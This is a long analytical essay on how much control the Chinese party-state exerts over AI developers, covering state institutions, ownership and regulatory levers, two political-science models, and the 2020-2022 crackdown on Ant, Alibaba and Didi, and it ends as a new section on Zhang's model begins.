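# How much control the Chinese party-state exerts over its AI developers

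## The developers, the state bodies above them, and the state's means of influence

Companies in China and the United States train AI models at a larger scale than those in any other country. Most Chinese developers, which here means companies that train large AI models, are private, but they operate under a one-party state. The Chinese Communist Party directs the government, and the party and the government bodies under it are together usually called the "party-state". The government has treated AI as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to put the country at the forefront of the field by 2030.

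Observers disagree about how much control the party-state has over the developers. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) reviewed company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents and concluded that control is looser. They found that the state mostly holds minority stakes, pays firms to follow its goals, and leaves daily business to their managers. A list of the state's powers cannot settle the disagreement, because officials may hold a power for years without using it on a developer. A company's obedience is also weak evidence of control when the company wanted the same thing as the state.

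### The developers

The largest developers are platform companies that were already rich before they trained language models. Alibaba runs online shops and China's leading cloud business, and trains the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and Baidu owns the main Chinese search engine. Huawei makes telecoms equipment, but it is included here because it trains models and designs the Ascend chips, the main Chinese substitute for chips from the American company Nvidia. These companies can fund their own AI work. In February 2025, Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan (about $55 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, according to *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026).

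The start-ups are smaller and better known abroad. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which bought roughly 10,000 advanced chips before the American export controls and paid for the research from its trading profits. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek reportedly received $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. The newest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is free for anyone to download. Zhipu, also in Beijing, uses the name Z.ai abroad. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and it has since trained models entirely on Huawei's chips. MiniMax and StepFun are both in Shanghai. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of corporate records, describes the five leading model start-ups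 as controlled by their founders, financed by the big technology companies and in some cases funded by the state.

The remaining developers are state laboratories. Shanghai has a national-level AI laboratory. Shenzhen has Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the provincial and city governments fund. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba started Zhejiang Lab as a joint venture in 2017, and American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* presents this arrangement as a model for other regions. Officials need no special means of influence over institutions that the state founded and funds. But the question of control is mainly about the companies, because they develop the best-known Chinese models.

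China also has many AI developers. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counted 15 organizations in China and 4 in the United States that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count leaves out American companies that keep their large models closed, so it does not measure which country is ahead. But it suggests that if Chinese officials put pressure on only one or two firms, they would not reach the whole industry.

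### Who decides what

Ministries formally write most of the rules, but the party's leadership and the party commissions to which the ministries report hold the political power. The table follows policy researcher Matt Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, with the aims simplified.

| Body | What it decides for developers | What it mostly wants |
|---|---|---|
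| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces the binding AI rules; registers and tests models before launch | Control of online content, and lately of other AI risks |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy among ministries; plans computing infrastructure | Growth through wide use of AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industrial standards; tests and certifies products; co-signs the CAC's rules | AI in industry |
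| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans research and funds national projects | Chinese versions of technology that others could withhold |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports, including exports of technology | Keeping sensitive technology at home |
| Provinces and cities | Hand out subsidies, contracts and local investment | Visible local success |

The CAC has the most direct link to the top leadership. It also serves as the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Since 2023, the science ministry has served as the office of a similar party commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government but never announced the assignment. Sheehan could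 not establish how the coordination works or how well.

The NDRC also leads AI Plus, the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy. AI Plus sets targets of 70% AI penetration in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not mention competition with the United States. For developers, it mostly brings customers, because it pushes factories, hospitals and government offices to buy their products.

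These bodies want different things from the same companies. The oldest tension is between control of content and growth, and the balance has shifted more than once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides the years since 2017 into an era of light regulation, a crackdown from 2020, a loosening from late 2022 as China tried to catch up, and a "crossroads" after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. The shift is partly visible in the bureaucracy. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of the main AI rules, after the CAC. Also in 2023, the government moved part of the CAC's authority over data to a new National Data Administration under the NDRC, which was told to put data to use rather than restrict access to it. The state-owned China National Data Group followed in October 2026 and is meant to support the country's AI ambitions, according to China Daily's *New data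 group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

The goal of self-sufficiency in chips conflicts with the goal of developing AI quickly, because developers want the best chips and the government wants them to buy Chinese ones. The city of Beijing subsidises both, refunding 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese-made chips and 30% on foreign ones. Local officials win promotion by showing results in favoured industries, so provinces copy one another's AI programmes and bid against each other for the same firms. Xi complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to go into AI, computing power and electric cars. Because of this competition, a company that dislikes its terms in one city can often find another that wants it, but the CAC will still regulate it there.

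### The means of influence

The party operates inside a company through a party committee, an organization of the Communist Party members who work there. The Company Law requires firms to provide the "necessary conditions" for the committee's activities, but Laband's *Fact Sheet* points out that it does not specify the committee's role. About 73% of private firms had a party organization by 2017, up from 21% in 2010. The party organization has a place on the board in state-owned companies, but no rule gives it one in private companies. *The Chinese Communist Party’s influence over businesses* (Almén and Carlsson, 2025) reports that many observers think the committees engage only in social activities, while much statistical research finds that they have some effect on how firms are run. Outsiders can seldom see what a committee has done inside a particular AI developer.

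A golden share is a small state shareholding, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The rights vary by deal, and the terms are rarely public. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. According to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a fund under the CAC bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023, and the subsidiary appointed a director with the same name as a CAC official. The purpose was to tighten control over a video site and a web browser. The CAC's fund also holds such stakes in ByteDance and the social network Weibo, which the Asia Society describes as acquired under government pressure. The state has therefore used golden shares on the parent companies of large developers. The documented aim, at least at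 Alibaba, was to control content on media platforms, which is quite different from controlling how models are trained.

Guidance funds are investment funds that governments set up to draw private money into favoured industries. A fund has the same rights as any investor with an equal stake, plus any others it negotiates. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Scanlon, 2025) reports that China had over 2,100 of them in 2022, with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, though many never raised their target amounts. There is now also a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces that want a share usually have to add their own money. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private-equity funds in 2025, according to data cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). That figure covers new money in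 all industries, not the state's share of AI companies. Cheng and Lim found that the state owned an average of 6.17% of 15 firms the government had named "AI National Champions", and none of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent or Huawei. They counted only holdings in the main company, which leaves out golden shares in subsidiaries. Some of the start-ups have also taken state money.

The power that developers meet most often is filing, the registration (*bei'an*) of an algorithm or AI service with the CAC. A filing is formally a notification, but it can work as an approval because the CAC tests the model first and a public service cannot properly launch without it. In July 2024 the CAC was sending auditors to ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and another start-up, 01.AI, to check whether their models reflected "core socialist values", according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's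 Achievements?*. Registration is also spreading to exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed that companies register before sending listed AI technologies abroad. Within about a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so, although the draft was still open for public comment until 15 November.

Governments also buy from developers and help them pay for computing, and they may attach conditions to either. Cities issue computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting chips. Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan to more than 40 firms in March 2025, and Shanghai set aside 6 billion yuan for vouchers that July. Hangzhou also pays developers a million yuan for making a model open source. Nye and Sun argue that such support gives the state "commanding leverage" that makes conformity a condition of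 doing business. That may well be true for a young firm without a rich parent company, but the vouchers matter little to the largest developers. Shanghai's whole allotment is less than a fiftieth of Alibaba's investment plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that money had never been his company's problem, but the lack of advanced chips was. State contracts probably matter more to Alibaba than vouchers do, since its cloud business, according to Nye and Sun, owes much of its growth to public bodies and state-linked firms.

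Officials can also use administrative guidance, which is an official request, often spoken and unpublished, that firms treat as hard to refuse. It has little legal force of its own, but it works because the people asking, or their colleagues, also decide on filings, contracts and investigations. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such a meeting is a consultation or an instruction. Firms may also guess what officials want and do it before anyone asks, a habit Nye and Sun call "proactive alignment". This leaves no trace, and to an outsider it looks exactly like a company following its own commercial judgement.

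The state can also put pressure on individuals through exit bans and detention. The exit and entry law of 2012 lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if he is a criminal suspect, if a court orders it in an unresolved civil case, or if a government department thinks his departure might harm national security or interests. That last ground is broad enough to cover an engineer with valuable knowledge. Anti-corruption investigators can hold suspects for months without a lawyer, including private businessmen suspected of bribery. Technology financiers have been affected too. The banker Bao Fan, who had arranged many of the sector's largest deals, disappeared in February 2023, and his firm later said that he was cooperating with an investigation. For AI companies the issue has mainly been travel, which comes up again in the case of Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus.

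Foreign governments most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand such help. On a broad reading, an agency could require a developer to hand over users' conversations or to alter a model, and the developer would have no practical way to refuse. Others point to the words "in accordance with law" and the lack of any detailed procedure, and doubt that the law reaches that far, particularly abroad. There is no well-documented public case of an agency using the law on an AI developer. But a developer that received such a demand would have to keep it secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

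## Two accounts of state and firm in China, and how evidence can tell them apart

Political scientists have two main accounts of how the Chinese state deals with business. In the first, called party-state capitalism, the party's goals of political survival and security now shape the economy, and officials make private firms serve those goals. In the second, called fragmented authoritarianism, policy emerges from bargaining among ministries, localities and firms, so central orders change as they pass down through the government. Scholars developed both accounts before DeepSeek or Moonshot existed, mostly by studying other industries.

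Scholars disagree partly because they come from different fields. An interviewee in *A Political Give and Take*, published by the Beijing business school CKGSB, saw a "massive gap" between specialists on Chinese politics, who have written about fragmentation since the late 1980s, and scholars of international relations, who picture a more cohesive state. But the scholars who coined "party-state capitalism" also specialize in Chinese politics, and they think China itself has changed.

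### Party-state capitalism

In *Party-state capitalism in China* (2021), the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai proposed the term "party-state capitalism" for an economy in which the survival of the Communist Party comes before development. Observers had long described China as "state capitalist", meaning that the state owned large companies and directed credit to speed up growth. Pearson and her colleagues argued that officials still use those tools, but also increasingly use the party's power to discipline private capital.

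A longer article, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), traces the change to the leadership's fears. Protests in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009, and then the Arab Spring, made leaders more anxious about unrest. The global financial crisis exposed China's dependence on exports. Edward Snowden's disclosures, including that the US had spied on Huawei's servers, made dependence on foreign technology look dangerous. In February 2014 the party set up the cyberspace commission that now stands above the CAC. Leaders began to treat economic questions as matters of national security, and to value political control over firms more than fast growth.

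Pearson and colleagues identify two signs of the new model. The first is a larger party-state presence inside firms, through the spread of party committees and through state funds that buy small stakes in private companies, usually under 3%. During the 2015 stock market crash, such funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares, and they eventually held stakes in half of all listed firms. The second is new security laws that place duties on companies. The article lists eight from 2014 to 2021, including a counter-terrorism law that requires telecoms and internet firms to help the authorities with decryption.

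The other sign is a demand for political loyalty. The property developer Ren Zhiqiang received an 18-year prison sentence for corruption in 2020, after he criticised the handling of COVID-19 and called Xi a clown. Foreign firms have also had to show loyalty. Pearson and her colleagues list about thirty multinationals and foreign organizations that came under pressure to apologise between 2017 and 2021, often because a map, T-shirt or website presented Taiwan or Hong Kong as separate from China.

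The share purchases show that the state can move a great deal of money quickly, but a 2% holding brings few votes, and a government may buy shares in a crash just to stop it. The apologies are better evidence of control, since the companies are unlikely to have offered them unprompted. But a company that wants to keep its Chinese customers loses little by apologizing, so an apology does not show that it would give up an important product or a large investment.

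The 2022 article set out to explain why the United States, Europe and other rich economies turned against Chinese companies, not to measure how far those companies obey the state. For that explanation, it was enough to show that foreign governments could no longer tell firm from state. The article adds that its model fits only part of the economy well, mainly large companies in strategic fields such as technology and communications, and firms whose products have military uses. It applies less to small firms that sell at home. AI developers are clearly in the part that fits.

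Jude Blanchette, a China analyst at a Washington think tank, described a similar change in *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."* (2020) and gave more detail on state investment. "China Inc." was the older label for a group of state-owned giants that worked with planners in Beijing. Blanchette thought the label no longer fitted because private and part-private firms had joined the state-owned ones and the party had extended its reach into all of them. He explained a policy, begun in 2013, that officials call a move from "managing enterprises" to "managing capital". The agency in charge of the central government's companies used to direct them itself. It now gives directions to state investment companies, which buy shares in other firms and can pass the directions on as shareholders or board members.

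Blanchette's main example is the Greek port of Piraeus. The state-owned shipping company COSCO bought a majority stake in the port, and in 2018 Huawei won the contract to replace the port authority's computer network. State banks and China's state grid company also moved into Greece. The firms evidently helped one another, but a Chinese port owner might well choose a Chinese supplier without any order from Beijing. Most of Blanchette's detailed evidence also concerns state-owned companies, and most AI developers are not state-owned.

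He qualified his argument by calling CCP Inc. an "ecosystem" rather than a coordinated network, and wrote that a growing number of firms pursue their own aims, some of which clash with Beijing's. He also thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to say precisely where party influence ends and a firm's autonomy begins. If he is right, we can't learn how often firms obey from a general description of the system, and have to look at particular disputes instead.

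### Fragmented authoritarianism

The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out this account in their 1988 book *Policy Making in China*, which drew largely on energy policy. The name joins two forces that, as Brødsgaard remarks, seem to contradict each other: China is an authoritarian state, yet its parts pursue different aims.

In rough outline, leaders in Beijing set a goal and leave ministries and provinces to carry it out. Those bodies have goals of their own, and they hold the staff, money and information that the policy needs. A ministry and a province also have the same formal rank, so neither can give the other orders. They bargain, and the centre changes the policy to win their cooperation. As a result, policy moves in small steps, and what happens in a city may differ a good deal from what the leadership announced.

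In the original version, nearly all the bargaining takes place among officials. Mertha's *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) added outsiders he called "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend time, money or reputation on getting a policy adopted. His examples were journalists, people in non-governmental organizations, and officials with only a marginal connection to the policy. They succeed by finding an agency whose interests match theirs and describing the issue in a way that gives the agency a reason to step in.

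One of Mertha's cases was a planned dam at Yangliuhu, near the 2,000-year-old irrigation works at Dujiangyan. As long as people discussed the dam as economic development for China's poorer west, the officials responsible for cultural relics had no standing to object. Opponents began describing it as a threat to China's heritage, which brought in the Cultural Relics Bureau and, through it, the Ministry of Culture. The authorities then dropped the plan. Mertha found a similar process in a less likely setting, the talks between China and the European Union from 2001 to 2006 over safety rules for cigarette lighters.

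AI companies can play the same part, probably better than an environmental group can. Cheng and Lim recount that in 2022 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body, to propose rules that would help bring self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily, to market. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature. These proposals alone don't show that either man changed policy, and a firm can ask the state for support without defying it.

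The main objection to the fragmented authoritarianism model is that it is out of date. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) examines how far policy-making under Xi has moved away from the model, using the programme to join military and civilian industry as its case. Scholars widely accepted the model at least until the time of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, according to the forum. Xi has since given party commissions more power over ministries and left much less room for journalists and activists like those in Mertha's cases. But his complaint in 2025 that every province was rushing into AI suggests that local governments still act independently, even when he dislikes the result.

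Mertha also saw limits to bargaining well before Xi took power. He noted that hardly anyone departs from the official line on Taiwan or Tibet, and that the state backs its condemnation of the spiritual movement Falun Gong with its coercive apparatus. So under either account, we would expect a firm to obey on these subjects.

### Why ownership settles little

Ownership alone may not show which account is right. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones. Large, successful firms of both kinds dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy. We therefore learn less about a firm's behaviour from knowing that it is private than we would in most market economies.

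Personal ties between company founders and the party-state can carry influence in either direction, though readers often take them as evidence that the party controls the firms. In 95 of China's 100 largest private companies, the founder or controlling figure had formal ties to the party-state, according to Milhaupt and Zheng, as cited by Cheng and Lim. Yet Milhaupt and Zheng thought that "capture of the state", meaning companies' influence over the state, explains Chinese capitalism better than ownership does. A seat in the legislature, for example, gives officials and founders a way to reach each other, but it does not show who gets their way in a dispute.

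### Two studies of AI policy

Cheng and Lim's study, a September 2025 working paper of the European Corporate Governance Institute, is the more detailed of two recent attempts to determine how much control the Chinese party-state exerts over AI developers. Cheng and Lim examined the state's dealings with firms as an investor, a regulator and a customer, and concluded that its control is fairly loose.

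State holdings in the 15 AI champions, which the government named between 2017 and 2019, average 6.17% but vary widely. As of 16 December 2024, ten of the companies had no state shareholding, while the camera maker Hikvision had 41.6% and the facial recognition company Yitu had 23.72%. Cheng and Lim write that the state holds shares in three of the companies, but their table lists five.

They also found that a minority investor can have a say in strategy. When a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile bought a stake in iFlytek, a speech recognition company, it gained a seat on the board and another on a new committee for long-term plans. At the insurer Ping An, the party secretary of a state investment company sits on the strategy committee, and Ping An reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions. That could mean the state investor has real influence, or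 that the members suggested nothing that managers opposed.

Cheng and Lim add that cities competing for firms enforce some regulations lightly. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis in 2022, although China had no national law on liability for their crashes. The delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. These examples fit fragmented authoritarianism well, because the companies got around cautious national rules with a city's help. But Beijing had not told either company to stop, so the cases show what firms can do when the centre is slow or undecided, which is easier than resisting a decision it has already made.

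Cheng and Lim read some of the Chinese state's contracts with AI firms and found strict limits on what the firms could do with government data. Earlier economic research had suggested that firms improve their products with surveillance data they receive through police contracts. Yitu had to hand a railway police bureau the source code of the system it built and delete the police's data from its own machines. Huawei, which ran a cloud service for Sichuan province, faced a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it failed to return the government's information and destroy all copies. Cheng and Lim present these terms as a correction to the picture of an all-embracing alliance between state and firms. Yitu's contract also shows that the police bureau had strong bargaining power, since Yitu would presumably have liked to keep its code. But the contracts do not show whether the parties followed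 them, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out secret data sharing.

The study has two larger limits. Because the government chose its champions by 2019, the sample leaves out ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which are among the most important companies today. The study also relies on charters, contracts and policy papers, which record what each side may do but seldom what happened when they disagreed. These documents show that the state usually prefers to offer money and sit on committees, but not how it would respond if a company took the money and ignored the committee.

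In a July 2025 study of changes over time, the Carnegie Endowment argued that China's leaders tighten control when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. That feeling depends on how Chinese technology compares with America's and on the health of the economy. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition, so a crackdown seemed to carry little risk. By the end of 2022 ChatGPT had shown that China was behind in language models, and growth had fallen to about 3%. The government softened its approach. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has a related model of how China regulates internet platforms.

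DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the pattern harder to apply. Chinese AI looked strong again, but the economy was still weak, and venture capital for AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. The two influences conflicted for the first time since 2017, and the Carnegie Endowment's researchers did not claim to know which would matter more.

The argument is plausible, but it is based on little more than one full cycle. Technological confidence and growth rose and fell together until 2025, so we cannot tell from the earlier years which mattered more. Other causes also contributed, including Xi's campaign against inequality and the party's centenary in 2021.

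The cycle is hard to use as a measure of control because it explains how much officials ask of firms, not how often firms comply. A ministry that relaxes a rule because growth is slow may still be able to impose it next year, while a ministry that companies and a rival ministry forced to relax the rule has more limited power. The final text of the regulation looks the same in both cases, so we need to know who wanted the change and why. The cycle also makes the date of each case important, since a company that gave in quickly in 2021 might have had more room to refuse in 2023.

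### Firms that act before anyone asks

Nye and Sun's "proactive alignment" is the hardest behaviour for either account to explain. They argue that technology companies learned the habit from the crackdown, and that officials now rarely need to threaten them. They call newer AI firms "policy-native" because, in their view, these firms have practised alignment from the start. They even argue that alignment is now the primary objective and that profit follows from it.

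Their examples fit that reading, but most also fit an ordinary commercial one. Alibaba announced its 380 billion yuan investment plan a week after Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. But American cloud companies were also spending huge sums on AI at the time, without any such meeting. By the autumn, Alibaba's cloud revenue was growing by 34% a year and it could not install servers fast enough to meet orders. Zhipu moved its training to Huawei's chips, as the government would have wished, but only after the United States had put it on a trade blacklist, which meant it needed a domestic supplier whatever its politics.

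In early 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Nye and Sun point out that this went well beyond anything in a policy document, and that the government did not promise direct support for open-source AI communities until March 2026. They think DeepSeek anticipated the party's wishes. But the order of events would be the same if DeepSeek had chosen openness for its own reasons and officials had made it policy after seeing it succeed.

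The best evidence for anticipation comes from DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. By 2021 the public and regulators had turned against computerised share trading, so the firm had a political danger to avoid. In April 2023 it announced that it would concentrate its resources on artificial general intelligence, ten months before the stock exchanges punished a leading rival. But its founder had been buying chips for years, and ChatGPT had appeared only five months before the announcement, so curiosity and the hope of profit may explain the decision just as well.

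Anticipating the state's reaction should count as control when the firm would otherwise have chosen differently. A manager who cancels a product because he expects an investigation is under control, even if no official has ever spoken to him. This kind of control may be very strong, since nobody has to enforce it. But a manager who would have made the same decision in California is not under control merely because the decision pleases officials. Nye and Sun's examples mostly do not let us tell these two managers apart.

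Evidence that a firm reversed a plan soon after a signal from officials, or accepted a loss that comparable firms elsewhere avoided, would help distinguish the two accounts. So would evidence that its managers complained in private or found a way to do part of what they had wanted. Public statements of support for the party, known in Chinese as *biaotai*, are much weaker evidence because executives make them routinely, for instance by submitting proposals to the annual legislative session that echo the state's priorities.

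### What counts as control

In the cases that follow, control means the chance that a firm does what the state wants when that conflicts with the firm's own interest. A firm's own interest is what it would choose if the state would neither reward nor punish it for the choice. If we counted state rewards and punishments, obeying a threat of closure would be in the firm's interest, and the definition would not treat even the strongest threats as control.

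On this definition, subsidies and contracts can be means of control, because they can lead a firm to do what it otherwise would not. But a state has much more power over a firm if it can make the firm bear the cost of cooperating than if it has to compensate the firm in full for every favour. In the latter case, the state is buying cooperation at the market price and will eventually run out of money. So we should note the cost to each side as well as the outcome.

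Control also varies with the demand. Officials may find it easy to have a chatbot's answer changed but hard to make the same developer use slower chips, so a single measure of control for a whole company would be misleading. Every government also has some control over business; American chip companies, for example, obey export controls that reduce their sales. China would differ if its officials made a wider range of demands, or could enforce them without a published law or a court that a firm could turn to.

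A conflict case is an episode in which the state wanted something that the firm would not have chosen itself. A calculation shows why these cases deserve most of the attention. Suppose that party-state capitalism and fragmented authoritarianism are equally likely to be right about a developer, which gives odds of 1 to 1. If we then learn that the developer did what the state wanted, we update the odds by multiplying them by the chance of compliance if party-state capitalism is right, divided by the chance of compliance if fragmented authoritarianism is right. The percentages in the table are invented.

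| Invented example | Chance of compliance, party-state capitalism | Chance of compliance, fragmented authoritarianism | Multiply the odds by, if the firm complies | Multiply the odds by, if the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and firm want the same thing | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| State and firm want different things | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.14 |

When the state and the firm want the same thing, the firm's compliance moves the odds of party-state capitalism from even to about 1.06 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 51%. In a conflict case, where they want different things, compliance moves the odds from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. It would take about twenty independent examples of compliance without conflict to shift our view as much as one example with it. A refusal in a conflict case is even more informative and would lower the odds to 1 to 7, a probability of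 about 12%.

Real evidence is messier than this. Episodes are rarely independent, because a company that sees a rival fined heavily will behave differently afterwards. Firms also often comply only partly or after a delay, which the table leaves out. And the disputes outsiders see are unrepresentative, because they may never learn of one if the firm gives in immediately and privately or if officials quietly drop the request. The visible cases could therefore make control look weaker or stronger than it is.

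### Four questions for each case

With these cautions in mind, we can ask four questions about each of the later episodes.

1. What did each part of the state want? A ministry that promotes growth and a regulator that worries about security may disagree. If they do, a firm that defies one of them may simply be obeying the other.
2. What did the firm want? Its earlier plans, its spending and the behaviour of similar firms abroad are better guides than what its executives said after officials had made their wishes known.
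3. Who gave way, and at what cost? A firm that changes the wording of a press release has given up much less than one that cancels a sale worth billions.
4. What did each account predict? We should settle this before looking at the outcome as far as possible, because a clever reader can make either account fit almost anything afterwards.

Party-state capitalism predicts that a large developer will comply quickly on anything the leadership treats as a matter of security, even when doing so badly hurts its business, and that government agencies will act together. Fragmented authoritarianism predicts that the firm will find an ally in some ministry or city government, and that it will comply only after a delay in which the demand changes. Both accounts predict that firms will have a good deal of freedom where the leadership has no strong view, and that they will obey on subjects such as Taiwan.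 The cases most likely to distinguish the accounts are therefore those where officials cared about the result, the firm stood to lose a lot of money, and at least one part of the state had a reason to take the firm's side.

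## The crackdown on internet platforms, 2020 to 2022, and its reversal

Between November 2020 and the middle of 2022, Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share offering, fined Alibaba a record sum and took the country's main ride-hailing app out of app stores. Their targets included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which now train some of China's leading models. This episode is the clearest example of how much the state can make a large technology company lose. All three main disputes are conflict cases.

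### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, runs the payment app Alipay and had built a large lending business around it. Banks put up most of the money for the loans and carried most of the risk. According to *China's markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020), Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 at a valuation of roughly $310 billion. That would have made it worth more than any of the four big state-owned banks.

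In late October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai attacking China's financial regulation. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and Ant's executives. The same day they published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), which cited the summons and the changing regulations and stated that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing".

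On 5 November Ant and its underwriters announced that they were calling off the Shanghai offering. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as a decision by the company and its underwriters, which the exchange "respects and supports". But the exchange itself had suspended the listing two days earlier, so official statements that a Chinese company dropped a plan voluntarily deserve some suspicion.

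In December 2020 regulators told Ant to separate payments from lending and to hold much more capital. Ant seemed slow to act, and in April 2021 they called it in again with more specific demands, as Zhang (2022) recounts in *Agility Over Stability*. Ant eventually sold half of its lending business to state companies, and Ma gave up control, according to a contributor to a forum held by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. A share buyback that month valued the company at $78.5 billion, almost 70% below its 2020 value, according to Fortune (2023).

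Some of the lost value had depended on avoiding the rules for banks. Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who wrote *Agility Over Stability*, told Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech* that Ant had been valued at about four times what a financial company would be because it presented itself as a technology company.

On 24 December 2020, the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, announced in one sentence on its website that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its sites and those of competitors. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion. In April 2021 the regulator fined the company 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.79 billion), equal to 4% of its 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021).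 Bloomberg News' *China fines Alibaba record US$2.8B after monopoly probe* (2021) put the fine at about 12% of a year's profit. Alibaba accepted it "with sincerity", Caixin Global (2021) reported, and its shares rose. Shareholders had lost more than 35 times the amount of the fine when the investigation was announced, before the regulator had proved any wrongdoing.

The ride-hailing company Didi came closest to open defiance. The CAC, the internet regulator, had reportedly advised it to postpone its New York listing and review its data security. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021, under pressure from its investors. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi later left the New York exchange. In July 2022 the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chief executive and president a million yuan each. The CAC's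 explanation, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022), lists 16 violations, mostly excessive collection of personal data. The CAC also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and kept its findings on national security secret.

The explanation never mentions the New York listing. DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022) also pointed out that the CAC did not show how it had calculated the fine, and that it applied laws to conduct that predated them. Other companies could not learn from the decision exactly which acts to avoid, but they could see what had happened to a firm that ignored the CAC's advice. The CAC then turned that advice into a rule that companies holding a lot of data must pass a security review before listing abroad. Didi's managers were able to refuse an informal request, but they lost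 far more by refusing than they could have gained by listing a few months earlier.

The companies' loss in market value was much larger than all the fines together. Inquirer Business' *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023) puts the combined loss of five companies listed in Hong Kong (Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and the online retailer JD.com) at roughly $1.1 trillion between the halt of Ant's $37 billion offering and July 2023. Their shares fell by 40% to 71%. Yu (2022) gives a loss of $2.1 trillion for all the companies in Hong Kong's main technology index in the 13 months after February 2021. But Yu's figure is measured from a record high, and both periods include COVID lockdowns and a slowing economy. Alibaba's one-day fall is better evidence of what regulators can do, because little else happened to the company that day.

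### Zhang's model

In *High Wire* (2024), Zhang tries to explain why regulators suddenly punished the platforms so hard after leaving them alone for years. She calls her explanation the "dynamic pyramid" and says its three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

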